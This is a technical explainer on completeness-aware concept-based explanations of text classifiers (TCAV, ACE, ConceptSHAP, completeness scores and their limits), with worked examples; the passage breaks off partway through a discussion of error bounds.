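# Completeness-aware concept discovery for text classifiers, and its limits for language models

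## What a concept-based explanation of a text classifier is

A text classifier sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples without producing rules that a person could read. A concept-based explanation describes what such a network does using a few recognisable patterns, such as complaints about wasted time, instead of its many internal numbers. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that finds such patterns automatically and measures whether they are complete, meaning that one can recover the classifier's decisions from the patterns alone.

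### Inside a film-review classifier

One network that Yeh and colleagues explained classifies film reviews from IMDB, with about 90% accuracy on unseen reviews. It is a small convolutional network, which processes text in overlapping windows of neighbouring words.

To explain the classifier, one first picks a layer and treats the network as two parts. The part up to that layer turns a review x into a long vector of numbers, the representation Φ(x). The rest is the prediction head, h, which turns the representation into a probability for each class. The whole classifier is then f(x) = h(Φ(x)). Because this network processes a text piece by piece, the representation is made up of smaller vectors, one for each snippet of ten consecutive words. One can therefore compare the vector for a snippet such as "wasting my time with a comment but this movie" with the vectors for snippets from other reviews.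 To choose the layer, Yeh and colleagues start at the one nearest the output and move back until they reach one that suits the user, since patterns tend to be more specific in earlier layers.

The more familiar way to explain a text classifier is to score the words in a text. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on variations of one text, and SHAP divides the prediction among the words using a rule from game theory. For a review that calls the script awful and the cast wonderful, either method might give "awful" a large negative weight and "wonderful" a smaller positive one. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, classes both methods as local. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) distinguishes local explanations, which concern the model's reasoning for one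 prediction, from global explanations, which concern its reasoning for any document.

To get a global explanation from local ones, somebody has to read the word lists for hundreds of reviews and generalise by eye, and two lists may suggest opposite conclusions. Words can also be the wrong unit of explanation. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how much a classifier of abusive comments relied on negative sentiment. They could not use LIME or SHAP because the classifier's inputs are words rather than sentiments, and hundreds of different words carry the same sentiment. Scores for single words also miss combinations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking case in which it matters that the same name occurs in both the claim and the evidence, which a score on either occurrence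 cannot express.

### How a direction can stand for a concept

An explanation can instead use directions in the network's representation as its units. If the network has learned to treat many words alike, their vectors should have something in common, often a direction.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They wrote toy film reviews from a template with slots for an adjective and a verb, and collected the model's vectors at the adjectives. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. In the model's first layer, the five methods gave directions with pairwise cosine similarities between 73% and 99%, compared with less than 3% with a random direction. One of these directions,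 found from 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, also separated pleasant from unpleasant words in ordinary web text. Removing the sentiment direction reduced a language model's above-chance accuracy on single-sentence film reviews by 76%. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but it is not evidence that the direction alone would be enough to reproduce the model's answers.

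A concept vector is a direction of this kind, scaled to length one. The inner product of a snippet's vector with the concept vector measures how far the snippet's vector extends in that direction. The snippets with the largest inner products illustrate the concept.

Finding a concept in the representation is easier than showing that the prediction head uses it. In a typical example of finding one, *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) reports that a second classifier could identify sentences with positive adjectives from the representation of a small network trained on IMDB reviews, with 87% accuracy on 60 held-out sentences. This makes it plausible that the network judges reviews by their adjectives, but doesn't establish it, because a representation can hold information that later layers never use. TCAV was designed to test whether those layers use the concept.

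### TCAV and ACE

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. The analyst names a concept and collects examples of it, say photographs of striped things, along with a set of random examples. The network computes representations for both sets, and a simple linear classifier learns to separate them. The direction at right angles to the separating boundary is the concept vector, v. For an input x and a class k, the sensitivity is then the directional derivative

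S(x) = ∇h_k(Φ(x)) · v,

which is the rate at which the score for class k rises when the representation moves a very small step along v. The TCAV score is the share of the inputs in class k for which S(x) is above zero. If a step towards "insults the acting" raises the negative score in 80 of 100 negative reviews, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so a concept that shifts every review by a hair's breadth scores a full 1.

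Even a meaningless set of examples yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random examples, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

Nejadgholi and colleagues applied the method to text. They completed the sentence "They are ..." with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, and used averages of the resulting representations as concept vectors. The very negative concept had a mean score of 0.87 for the class "toxicity", 0.92 for "insult" and 0 for "obscene". The neutral and positive concepts scored 0 for every class. These scores describe the classifier as a whole, which a word list would not do. In one example, the classifier gave "I saw these people" a toxicity probability of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible" raised it to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful" left it at 0.01.

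The scores need careful handling. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show that the vector can depend strongly on the examples that do not contain the concept, and that analysts choose these examples rather arbitrarily. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent across layers, and that vectors for different concepts can be entangled. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes what may be the worst defect for explanation, which is that a concept's score includes the contribution of other concepts that tend to occur with it. If harsh reviews are also long, a concept for length may score well because of the harshness.

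More fundamentally, TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and collected examples for, and these may be the wrong ones. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts and their examples automatically. ACE starts from about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions, so that the pieces range from textures to whole objects. It passes every segment through the network and groups the resulting representations into 25 clusters with k-means. It then keeps the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre and discards clusters that are small or come from only one or a few images. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept, and ACE ranks these candidates by their TCAV scores.

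ACE can find concepts that an analyst would not have tested. In a widely used image classifier, the top concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. They worked only with images and left text to future work.

Both methods rate concepts one at a time. Yeh and colleagues object that an analyst may have ten concepts with high TCAV scores and still be unable to account for the predictions, since all ten may be variants of the same thing or may not apply to half the cases. A derivative also measures only the effect of a small step along one direction, so it can miss a concept that matters in combination with another. Ghorbani and colleagues did test the concepts ACE had found. The five top-ranked concepts per class were enough to bring the network to within 80% of its original accuracy,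 and removing those five led it to misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. But the search itself does not favour a set of concepts that is jointly sufficient, and Yeh and colleagues set out to fill this gap.

### Completeness, readability and faithfulness

Completeness is a property of a whole set of concepts. Suppose each snippet in a thousand reviews is replaced by four numbers measuring how strongly it points along each of four concept vectors. If a rule can predict the classifier's output on nearly every review from those numbers alone, the set is close to complete. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) similarly defines completeness as whether the concept representations keep enough information to recover the model's outputs. Yeh and colleagues compare the predictions made from the concepts with the reviews'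 true labels rather than the classifier's outputs, and rescale the resulting accuracy into a score.

Readability is how easily a person can say what a concept is. The film-review concepts of Yeh and colleagues vary widely in readability. Among the 500 snippets closest to one concept, the most frequent words include "worst", "awful" and "waste", and almost anyone could name it easily. For another, the most frequent words include "movies", "like", "see", "movie", "love", "good" and "character". Yeh and colleagues suggest that this concept concerns the plot, which may be right, but another reader could easily name it differently. Agreement between readers is one way to measure readability. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's image concepts in a word, a little over half on average chose the most common word or a synonym. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based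 Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) approximates readability without readers, by computing how similar in meaning a concept's most activating words are.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Suppose a film-review classifier relies entirely on the rating some reviewers type at the end, such as "2 out of 10". An explanation that attributes its predictions to scornful adjectives is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds to a reader. Changing the adjectives but not the rating would reveal this, because the prediction would stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against having people judge faithfulness by inspecting explanations, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. They also advise against tests that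 use true labels, because these introduce human ideas of what the model should do. This is a reason not to treat a label-based completeness score as a measure of faithfulness.

The invented classifier shows how an explanation can have high completeness without being faithful. Reviewers who give a film 2 out of 10 usually write scornfully about it, so a concept vector for scornful adjectives would recover most of the verdicts. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the same point about software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Such models generally use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly. Race is correlated with both in the data, so a second model that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, but the explanation "because they are black" would be false about the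 first model's computation. Concept vectors are closer to the computation they explain, because they lie in the classifier's own representation, whereas Rudin's second model can use information the first never received. They can still give an unfaithful explanation, because the head may not use everything the representation holds.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a set of concepts that recovers all of a classifier's decisions also explains them faithfully. Yeh and colleagues come close to assuming this when they write that a high completeness score with concepts that make no sense to people may mean the network bases its decisions on something hard to explain. That is possible, but the concepts could also merely correlate with what the network uses.

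Rudin concludes that, for serious decisions, one should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining existing black boxes. A concept bottleneck is the concept-based version of this proposal, a classifier whose decision has to pass through a layer of named concepts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this option but give a practical reason to explain existing models, which is that many users already have a model that performs well and replacing it would take considerable resources. However, Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. They point to attention weights, which researchers took for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

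The classifier that uses only star ratings is hypothetical, and it shows only that a complete and readable explanation can be wrong. Evidence from real classifiers is needed to determine whether a set of concepts can have one of these three properties without the others in practice.

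## How the method finds a complete set of concepts

Yeh and colleagues start from a trained classifier and keep its weights fixed. They train a set of m directions in its representation, along with a small extra network, so that the classifier's prediction head can still label texts correctly when it receives only what those directions capture. The method has two versions. *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) builds concepts from existing clusters of snippets and offers two measures of completeness. The 2020 version, published at NeurIPS, needs no clusters and has a single measure. The film-review concepts described above came from this later version.

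### From a review to concept scores

The method first cuts a review into overlapping snippets x₁, ..., x_T of ten words each. If the window moves one word at a time, a 200-word review has 191 snippets. The method then scales each snippet's vector of d numbers to length one, so the result, φ(x_t), keeps only the vector's direction. Some networks mix the whole text together before the chosen layer, so no vector belongs to a particular snippet. For these networks, the method treats the whole text as one snippet, and T is 1.

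Next comes the inner product of φ(x_t) with each of the concept vectors c₁, ..., c_m. Since all these vectors have length one, the inner product is 1 when snippet and concept point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The method sets every value below a threshold β to zero. Yeh and colleagues reason that a small inner product shows only that the snippet is not close to the concept, so its exact size has no meaning worth keeping. The method then divides the m values that remain by their joint length, which makes them a unit vector again:

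v(x_t) = u / ‖u‖, where u_j = ⟨φ(x_t), c_j⟩ if this is at least β, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the representation has two dimensions, the concept vectors are c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0, 1), and the threshold β is 0.3. A snippet's inner products with the concepts are its two coordinates. A snippet at (0.28, 0.96) falls below the threshold on c₁, so it becomes (0, 0.96), and rescaling it to length one gives (0, 1). A snippet at (0.6, 0.8) is above the threshold on both concepts and already has length one, so it doesn't change. If c₁ stands for complaints about wasted time and c₂ for insults to the acting, the first snippet counts only as an insult to the acting, and the second as a mixture of the two.

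The concept scores of a text are the results for all its snippets, joined in order. A text made up of these two snippets has the scores (0, 1, 0.6, 0.8). In general, a text with T snippets has T·m scores for m concepts. With four concepts, the 200-word review above would have 764 scores rather than four, and their positions show where in the review each concept occurs.

When the threshold β is zero or higher, a snippet that points away from a concept vector gets the same value as a snippet unrelated to it, so each concept vector registers only one end of a direction. Tigges and colleagues found single directions with positive words at one end and negative words at the other. This method needs two concept vectors to register both ends of such a direction, which may be part of the reason two of the four film-review concepts are mostly negative and two are mostly positive.

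Dividing by the length also removes most of the information about how strongly a snippet expresses the concepts. Yeh and colleagues do this for numerical stability. In a representation with more than two dimensions, one snippet might have inner products of 0.4 and 0 with the two concepts, and another 0.99 and 0. Both become (1, 0). The scores therefore show which concepts a snippet contains and in what proportions, but a faint complaint and a furious one can get the same scores.

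The formula is also undefined for a snippet with no value above β, because it would divide by a length of zero. The open-source library *concept based xai* (Kazhdan, 2022), which includes an independent re-implementation of the method, adds 0.00001 to the divisor, so such a snippet keeps scores of zero. Its code also divides by the sum of the values instead of their length. The snippet at (0.6, 0.8) then becomes roughly (0.43, 0.57), and each snippet's scores can be read as proportions. Because of these small changes, two implementations of the method can give a recovery network different inputs.

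That network, g, is an ordinary two-layer network with 500 hidden units that turns the T·m concept scores back into T·d numbers, the shape of the original representation. The original prediction head h receives the rebuilt representation in place of the real one, and its output h(g(v(x))) is the prediction made from concepts alone. Because g takes the scores of all snippets together, it can use one snippet's scores to rebuild another's vector. Kazhdan's default recovery network seems to rebuild each part separately, since its size depends on the number of concepts and the width of a single part's vector.

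Yeh and colleagues give two reasons for keeping h instead of taking the simpler approach of training a new network to map concept scores directly to labels. Keeping h makes the measure depend on the architecture and learned weights of the classifier under study, and training g alone takes much less computation than training a whole new network. The dependence on h makes the result more than a fact about the data. A new network could use the concept scores in a way unrelated to the classifier, whereas the rebuilt representation must at least work as an input to the classifier's own later layers.

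### The completeness score

Completeness compares three accuracies on the same held-out texts. Let F be the classifier's own accuracy, r the accuracy of random guessing, and A the best accuracy that any recovery network can reach from the concept scores. In symbols,

A = sup_g P[y = argmax_k h_k(g(v(x)))] and F = P[y = argmax_k f_k(x)],

where y is the true label of text x and k runs over the classes. The completeness score of the concepts is

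η(c₁, ..., c_m) = (A − r) / (F − r).

Concepts score 0 if they allow predictions no better than guessing, and 1 if they preserve the classifier's full accuracy. Subtracting r matters because random guessing already gives 50% accuracy on a two-class problem.

The four film-review concepts have a score of 0.97. With F = 0.9 and r = 0.5, A = 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.888, so the head labels about 88.8% of reviews correctly from the concepts alone. On the 12,500 reviews that Yeh and colleagues set aside for testing, that is about 150 fewer correct labels than the original classifier produces. The same score can mean a larger loss of accuracy when there are more classes. For a classifier with 50 equally common classes and the same 90% accuracy, r is 0.02, and a score of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of 87.4%, a loss of 2.6 percentage points instead of 1.2.

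Nobody can search every possible g, so in practice one trains a single network of fixed size and uses its accuracy, which may fall short of the true maximum. A low score therefore does not prove that the concepts lack the information, because g may have been too small or poorly trained.

The completeness score can also exceed 1, because both accuracies are measured against the true labels and a recovery network might correct some of the classifier's mistakes. If the concepts led to the right label in 91% of cases, the film-review classifier would have a score of 1.025.

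The definition also covers texts that can carry several labels at once. Yeh and colleagues treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and use the accuracy over all of them. They also note that the classifier can be left out by replacing both of its parts with functions that return their input unchanged. The score then measures how well a set of concepts accounts for the labels in a dataset, independent of any model.

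### What the training maximises

Accuracy is a poor target for training, because it changes only in jumps, when a prediction crosses from one class to another. The method therefore maximises a smoother quantity, together with two terms meant to make the concepts readable:

mean of log h_y(g(v(x))) + λ₁ N(c) − λ₂ D(c),

where

N(c) = (1/mK) Σ_k Σ_{x ∈ T_k} φ(x) · c_k

and

D(c) = (1/(m(m − 1))) Σ_{j≠k} c_j · c_k.

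Here T_k is the set of K training snippets closest to concept k, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights the user sets. Training updates the concept vectors and the recovery network but leaves the classifier unchanged.

The log-likelihood term is the logarithm of the probability that the head assigns to a review's true label from the rebuilt representation. A review whose true label gets a probability of 0.6 contributes −0.51, and one whose true label gets 0.9 contributes −0.11, although both count as correct in an accuracy measurement. This is the only term that involves the classifier's decisions. The completeness score also uses the true label as its target.

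N(c) is the average inner product between a concept vector and its K nearest snippets. Raising it pulls each vector towards the middle of a tight group of snippets, so a person who reads the nearest ones should find something in common among them. Yeh and colleagues describe the aim as explanation by ostensive definition, or explaining a thing by pointing at examples of it. But N(c) measures closeness in the classifier's representation, and whether snippets that are close there also look alike to a person depends on the classifier.

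K, the number of nearest snippets used for each concept, is half the average class size. For 37,500 training reviews in two equal classes, that would be 9,375 snippets per concept. Training uses small batches, and within a batch K is half of the batch size times the average share of a class, so a batch of 128 reviews has K = 128 × 0.5 / 2 = 32. Kazhdan's code picks the nearest snippets again in every batch, so the group that attracts a concept vector changes as the vector moves.

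D(c) is the average inner product between different concept vectors. Subtracting it from the objective makes the method less likely to find the same concept twice. Suppose again that c₁ = (1, 0). If c₂ is (0, 1), D is 0. If c₂ moves to (0.8, 0.6), D rises to 0.8, and with λ₂ = 0.1, the value that Yeh and colleagues used for film reviews, the objective falls by 0.08. The method can still keep two concepts this similar, but only if moving c₂ offsets that loss by raising the probability of the correct label on a typical review from 0.90 to at least about 0.975.

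This term pushes the vectors past right angles, because a negative inner product raises the objective. For two concepts, the best arrangement under this term alone is a pair of opposite vectors. For m concepts, the average inner product between pairs cannot go below −1/(m − 1), because the squared length of the vectors' sum cannot be negative. Four concepts reach this limit when they are spread evenly, with an inner product of −1/3 between each pair. Although opposite vectors would be redundant for many purposes, both are useful here because the threshold makes each register only the snippets on its own side.

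The penalty does not always prevent duplicates. For a classifier of animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues trained 70 concepts and then deleted one concept from each pair whose inner product exceeded 0.95, leaving 53.

Stochastic gradient descent optimises all the terms together. Each step adjusts the vectors and g slightly to improve the objective on one batch.

Yeh and colleagues update g and the concepts at the same time, rather than retraining g to its optimum after every change to the concepts. When training settles, g is at least locally optimal for the final concepts. The search takes little computation because most of the network stays fixed. Finding the concepts and scoring their importance took less than 20 minutes for the film reviews and about 3 hours for the animal photographs, on a single 1080 Ti graphics card.

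### The topic-model reading

Yeh and colleagues also give the log-likelihood term a statistical interpretation, borrowed from topic models. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of hidden topics, and a supervised topic model also predicts a label from that mixture. In the version used here, each snippet x_t gives rise to a hidden topic assignment z_t, and the assignments of all the snippets together determine the label y. The probability of the label then averages over everything the hidden assignments might be:

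log P(y | x) = log ∫ P(y | z) P(z | x) dz ≈ log P(y | E[z | x]).

The approximation on the right replaces the average over all possible assignments with a single calculation at the average assignment. The concept scores v(x) correspond to E[z | x], and the recovery network followed by the head corresponds to P(y | ·). Older topic models alternate between estimating the topics and estimating the rest, while this method trains both in one round of gradient descent.

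A reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper objected that the approximation "seems extremely poor" unless the variance of the assignments is small, and asked for a reason to believe that it is. To see the problem, suppose z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is positive exactly when z is above 0.6. The true probability of a positive label is 0.5, but the approximation gives 0 because the average of z is 0.5, which is below 0.6. If z were 1 with probability 0.99, the approximation would give 1 instead of 0.99, and the error would hardly matter.

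The published paper keeps the approximation but does not argue that the variance is small. This weakens the claim that the concepts are topics in a statistical sense. It has little effect on the method itself, because the method computes v(x) directly from the snippets without sampling hidden assignments, and its completeness score is a measured accuracy that does not depend on whether the topic model is right.

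### ConceptSHAP: dividing the score among concepts

A completeness score describes a whole set of concepts, but users will usually also want to know which concepts matter most. Yeh and colleagues divide the score among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. They call each concept's share its ConceptSHAP score, though some later papers use "ConceptSHAP" for the whole discovery method.

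The idea is to add the concepts one at a time and note how much completeness rises when each one joins. The rise depends on which concepts are already there, so one averages over every possible order. For a set C of m concepts, the share of concept c_i is

s_i = Σ_{S ⊆ C∖{c_i}} [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S ∪ {c_i}) − η(S) ].

The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of a group S come before c_i. The second is the gain from adding c_i to S.

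Suppose one concept has a completeness of 0.6 alone, a second has 0.5 alone, and the two together have 0.9. The first concept adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.5. The second concept adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is 0.4. The two shares add up to 0.9.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the score that satisfies four conditions:

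- Efficiency: the shares add up to the completeness of the whole set.
- Symmetry: two concepts that make the same difference to every group of other concepts have equal shares.
- Dummy: a concept that never changes the completeness of any group has a share of zero.
- Additivity: if one adds two completeness measures together, each concept's share under the sum is the sum of its shares under the two measures.

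These conditions make the division fair, but they don't make a concept's share a measure of how much the classifier uses it. Two near-copies of one concept might each have a completeness of 0.8 alone and still only 0.8 together. Each would then get a share of 0.4, and a user who saw only that number might think the concept fairly minor. However, two concepts that are useless alone but sufficient together get 0.5 each, whereas TCAV could miss them both.

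Calculating exact shares requires knowing the completeness of every subset of concepts. Four concepts have 16 subsets, but 53 have about nine quadrillion, and strictly speaking each subset needs its own recovery network. Yeh and colleagues therefore estimate the shares by regression, using the technique that SHAP uses to explain single predictions.

The published figures do not quite satisfy the efficiency condition. The four film-review shares in the 2020 paper add up to 0.90, while the completeness of the set is 0.97. In the 2019 version, the shares of five film-review concepts add up to 1.21, while the completeness is 0.995. Neither version discusses the difference. Errors in the regression or in training the recovery networks could explain it, but with so few concepts, an exact calculation over all subsets should have been feasible. It seems best to treat the published shares as a rough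 ranking.

ConceptSHAP also has a version for single classes. For class j, one measures accuracy only on the held-out texts whose true label is j:

η_j = (A_j − r_j) / (F − r),

where A_j is the accuracy from concepts on those texts and r_j the accuracy of guessing on them. The denominator still refers to all the texts, and the recovery network is the one trained for the whole set. Suppose that the film-review concepts led to the right label for 95% of the negative reviews and 82.6% of the positive ones. Completeness would be 1.125 for the negative class and 0.815 for the positive class, and with equal numbers of each, the average is the overall 0.97. By additivity, a concept's shares for the separate classes average to its overall share in the same way. In the animal classifier, a concept whose nearest image patches show grass is important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, presumably because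 photographers find all three in grassland.

Neither version shows whether a concept counts for or against a class. A concept of scornful phrases can have a large share for the positive class, because the absence of scorn helps the head recognise a favourable review. In the 2019 version, Yeh and colleagues used TCAV scores to assign each film-review concept to a class. In the 2020 version, they inferred the class from the snippets and checked it by adding snippets to reviews and seeing how the predictions changed.

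### The choices left to the user

The objective does not determine the layer, the number of concepts m, the threshold β, the weights λ₁ and λ₂ or the form of g. The reviewer who doubted the topic-model approximation listed all of these and complained that the paper hardly discussed them. That reviewer particularly criticized the advice to stop at a layer that the user is happy with: "Happiness strikes me as an extremely ..." Another reviewer noted that Yeh and colleagues had not compared results across layers.

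According to the authors' reply, the choice of layer depends on the size of the pieces a user wants to look at. In the animal classifier, the layer they chose responds to squares of 127 by 127 pixels, about half the width of the image. An earlier layer, which responds to squares of 95 by 95 pixels, gave smaller concepts, such as eyes instead of heads, as well as fur and sand. For text, the equivalent choice is between short phrases and longer passages. This makes the advice more concrete, but it also confirms that there is no single right set of concepts, since each suitable layer gives its own explanation of the classifier.

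Yeh and colleagues tested how sensitive the method is to the weights λ₁ and λ₂ and the threshold β. On artificial images with planted shapes, they varied the weights between 0.05 and 0.3 and the threshold between 0 and 0.3. Completeness stayed above 0.93, and so did a score for how well the concepts matched the planted shapes. The animal image classifier needed much larger weights of 10, with a threshold of 0, and its completeness stayed above 0.9 for weights between 2 and 20. For film reviews, they used weights of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.3, and they report no comparable test of other values. Their evidence that the method is insensitive to these settings therefore comes only from images. The animal classifier's weights were also a hundred times those used for film reviews, which shows that a user cannot carry settings over from one classifier to another.

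The paper's general rule is to choose the largest λ₁ and λ₂ that still give a high completeness score, usually above 0.95. This is a sensible way to get the most readable concepts while keeping completeness high. But a user who follows the rule has chosen the settings to score above 0.95, so a score such as 0.97 shouldn't be treated as an independent discovery about the classifier. It would be more informative to know how few concepts one can use, or how readable they can be, before the score drops.

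Choosing the number of concepts, m, requires a similar compromise. More concepts preserve more information, so completeness tends to rise with m, but they also give a reader more to take in. Yeh and colleagues plot completeness against m for both sets of images, but for the film reviews they report only the result for four concepts.

They replied that a single linear layer also works for g if the head is trained along with it. On the animal photographs, this variant again gave interpretable concepts with high completeness, and they concluded that the form of g matters little as long as it is flexible enough. But once the head's weights can change, the score no longer measures what the original head can do with the concepts, and measuring that was the first reason for keeping h. Kazhdan's code freezes the head by default and offers training it as an option, so anyone comparing two completeness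 scores needs to know which setting each used.

The reviewer found the answers convincing and raised the paper's score. The summary recommending that the conference accept the paper also describes the early doubts as resolved. In their reply, Yeh and colleagues settled how the training works and how much computation it needs. They also gave users reasonable advice on choosing the layer and m, but no procedure that would lead two users to the same concepts.

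### How the 2019 version differs

The October 2019 version of the method began by clustering snippets of text. For film reviews, Yeh and colleagues slid a ten-word window over the text, computed a vector for each snippet and grouped the vectors with k-means, separately for positive and negative text. Two penalties then enforced that each concept was salient to as few clusters as possible and that no two concepts were salient to the same cluster. The terms N(c) and D(c) later replaced these penalties. Yeh and colleagues also used a different classifier, a version of the language model BERT with 94% accuracy, and found five concepts for it.

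There was no recovery network and no threshold. One of the two definitions of completeness keeps only the part of the representation that lies in the space spanned by the concept vectors, passes it to the head and measures how much of the classifier's performance survives:

η⁽¹⁾ = (R − L_concepts) / (R − L_full).

L_full is the classifier's total loss, a measure of its errors, on the held-out texts. L_concepts is the loss after the projection, and R is the loss when the head receives only zeros. The score depends only on the space that the concept vectors span, so rotating the vectors within that space doesn't change it. The clusters were therefore needed to choose particular directions. In the 2020 version, the threshold β and the pull towards nearby snippets choose the directions, since rotating the vectors changes which snippets pass β.

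The other definition takes the same part of the representation away and measures how far the classifier's predictions stop varying from text to text:

η⁽²⁾ = 1 − var(h(Φ(x) − P(x))) / var(h(Φ(x))),

where P(x) is the projection of Φ(x) onto the space of the concepts. If the head gives every text the same prediction once the concepts are gone, the score is 1.

The two definitions disagreed almost completely on the images with planted shapes, although one might expect that removing concepts that are enough for the decisions would affect those decisions. Concepts trained for η⁽¹⁾ scored 1.0 on that measure but only 0.21 on η⁽²⁾, and concepts trained for η⁽²⁾ scored 1.0 on that measure but 0.0 on η⁽¹⁾. The first result would make sense if the representation also carried the same information in other directions, because the head could then still distinguish images without the concepts.

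The 2020 version keeps the idea behind η⁽¹⁾ but replaces the projection with the recovery network, and it drops η⁽²⁾. A completeness of 0.97 in the 2020 sense therefore comes from testing what the head can do with the concepts, but not what it does without them. The two versions are easy to confuse because Google's page for the 2020 publication by Yeh and colleagues has the older abstract, with its two definitions, under the newer title.

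## What completeness guarantees, and what it does not

A high completeness score proves that the concept scores retain information about the true labels. The recovery network receives only a review's concept scores, so if the head then labels 88.8% of unseen reviews correctly, those scores must contain enough information to do so. Poor training of the recovery network can only make the completeness score too low, so it doesn't weaken this conclusion. Chance also has little effect, because with 12,500 test reviews, the standard error of an 88.8% accuracy is about 0.3 percentage points, or 0.007 on the completeness scale.

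To draw a stronger conclusion, Yeh and colleagues assume that the scores of a complete set of concepts are sufficient statistics for the classifier's output, meaning that the scores keep everything in the text that affects it. Some recovery network could then bring the rebuilt prediction h(g(v(x))) close to the classifier's own prediction f(x) on every text. A high completeness score is compatible with this assumption but does not establish it, because the completeness score depends only on whether the top predicted class matches the label. For example, accuracy would not change if the reconstruction turned every probability of 0.99 into 0.51.

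### What a low score means

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the definition with an invented classifier that computes XOR, or "exclusive or". Its input is m independent features, each equally likely to be present or absent, and it answers yes when an odd number of them are present. There is one concept for each feature. The completeness score is 1 with all m concepts and 0 if any one is missing. Without that concept, no recovery network can do better than guessing, because the missing feature is as likely to reverse the answer as to leave it unchanged.

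Suppose m is 20. A set containing 19 of the 20 right concepts gets the same score as a set of 19 irrelevant ones. A low score therefore shows that a set of concepts is not enough, but not that the concepts in it are unimportant. A search that adds concepts one at a time and keeps only those that raise the score would keep none, because no concept raises the score until the other 19 are in place. ConceptSHAP handles this case better because it gives each of the 20 concepts an equal share of 0.05.

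Negation gives text classifiers a milder form of the same problem. "Good" and "not bad" are both praise, so the sentiment depends on the adjective and the negation together. A concept for positive adjectives can still score well alone, because reviewers negate far fewer than half of their adjectives. If they negated half, it would score close to 0.

### From reconstruction to completeness

Recovering the representation is harder than recovering labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this as well as any linear method can, because it finds the m directions that leave the smallest squared error when each vector is projected onto their span. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, the first m principal components also maximise a version of completeness that replaces accuracy with squared error. The head must preserve distances, the classifier must give a probability of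 1 to the true label of every text, the method must treat each text as one snippet, the concept scores must be plain inner products, and the recovery network must be linear.

The proof starts from the fact that PCA gives the smallest error in the representation. Because the head preserves distances, PCA also gives the smallest error in the output. The outputs are exactly the labels, so this is the smallest error against the labels.

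Yeh and colleagues call these assumptions "extremely stringent". If the head preserves distances and gives all positive reviews the same output, all positive reviews must have the same representation. A two-class classifier would then have only two distinct representations, and it is easy to find a direction that separates two points. The proposition therefore gives no reason to use PCA on a real classifier, whose head can magnify a small error in one direction and be unaffected by a large error in another.

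*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, by Kůr and colleagues, replaces the distance-preserving head with a limit on how far the head can magnify errors. The framework covers any method with an encoder, which turns the representation Φ(x) into concept scores C(x), and a decoder D, which turns the scores back into a representation. It defines three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

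- Reconstruction error (RE) is the distance between Φ(x) and the rebuilt representation D(C(x)).
- Fidelity error (FE) is the distance between the classifier's output f(x) and h(D(C(x))), the output that the original head gives for the rebuilt representation.
- Model completeness error (MCE) is the distance between f(x) and the best prediction of it that any function could make from C(x), with or without the original head.

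The main theorem is that

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE,

where L is the head's Lipschitz constant. This constant limits magnification: if two representations are a distance d apart, the head's outputs for them are at most L · d apart. The second inequality follows directly, because FE compares the outputs that the same head gives for Φ(x) and D(C(x)). The first holds because decoding the scores and applying the original head is one of the functions that the definition of MCE allows, and the best function cannot do worse.

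Suppose the head computes 3z₁ + 0.1z₂ from a representation with two numbers. Its Lipschitz constant is about 3, so a reconstruction error of 0.2 can change the output by at most about 0.6. An error of 0.2 in z₁ changes the output by 0.6, but the same error in z₂ changes it by only 0.02. The bound is about 0.6 for both errors because it covers the worst case.

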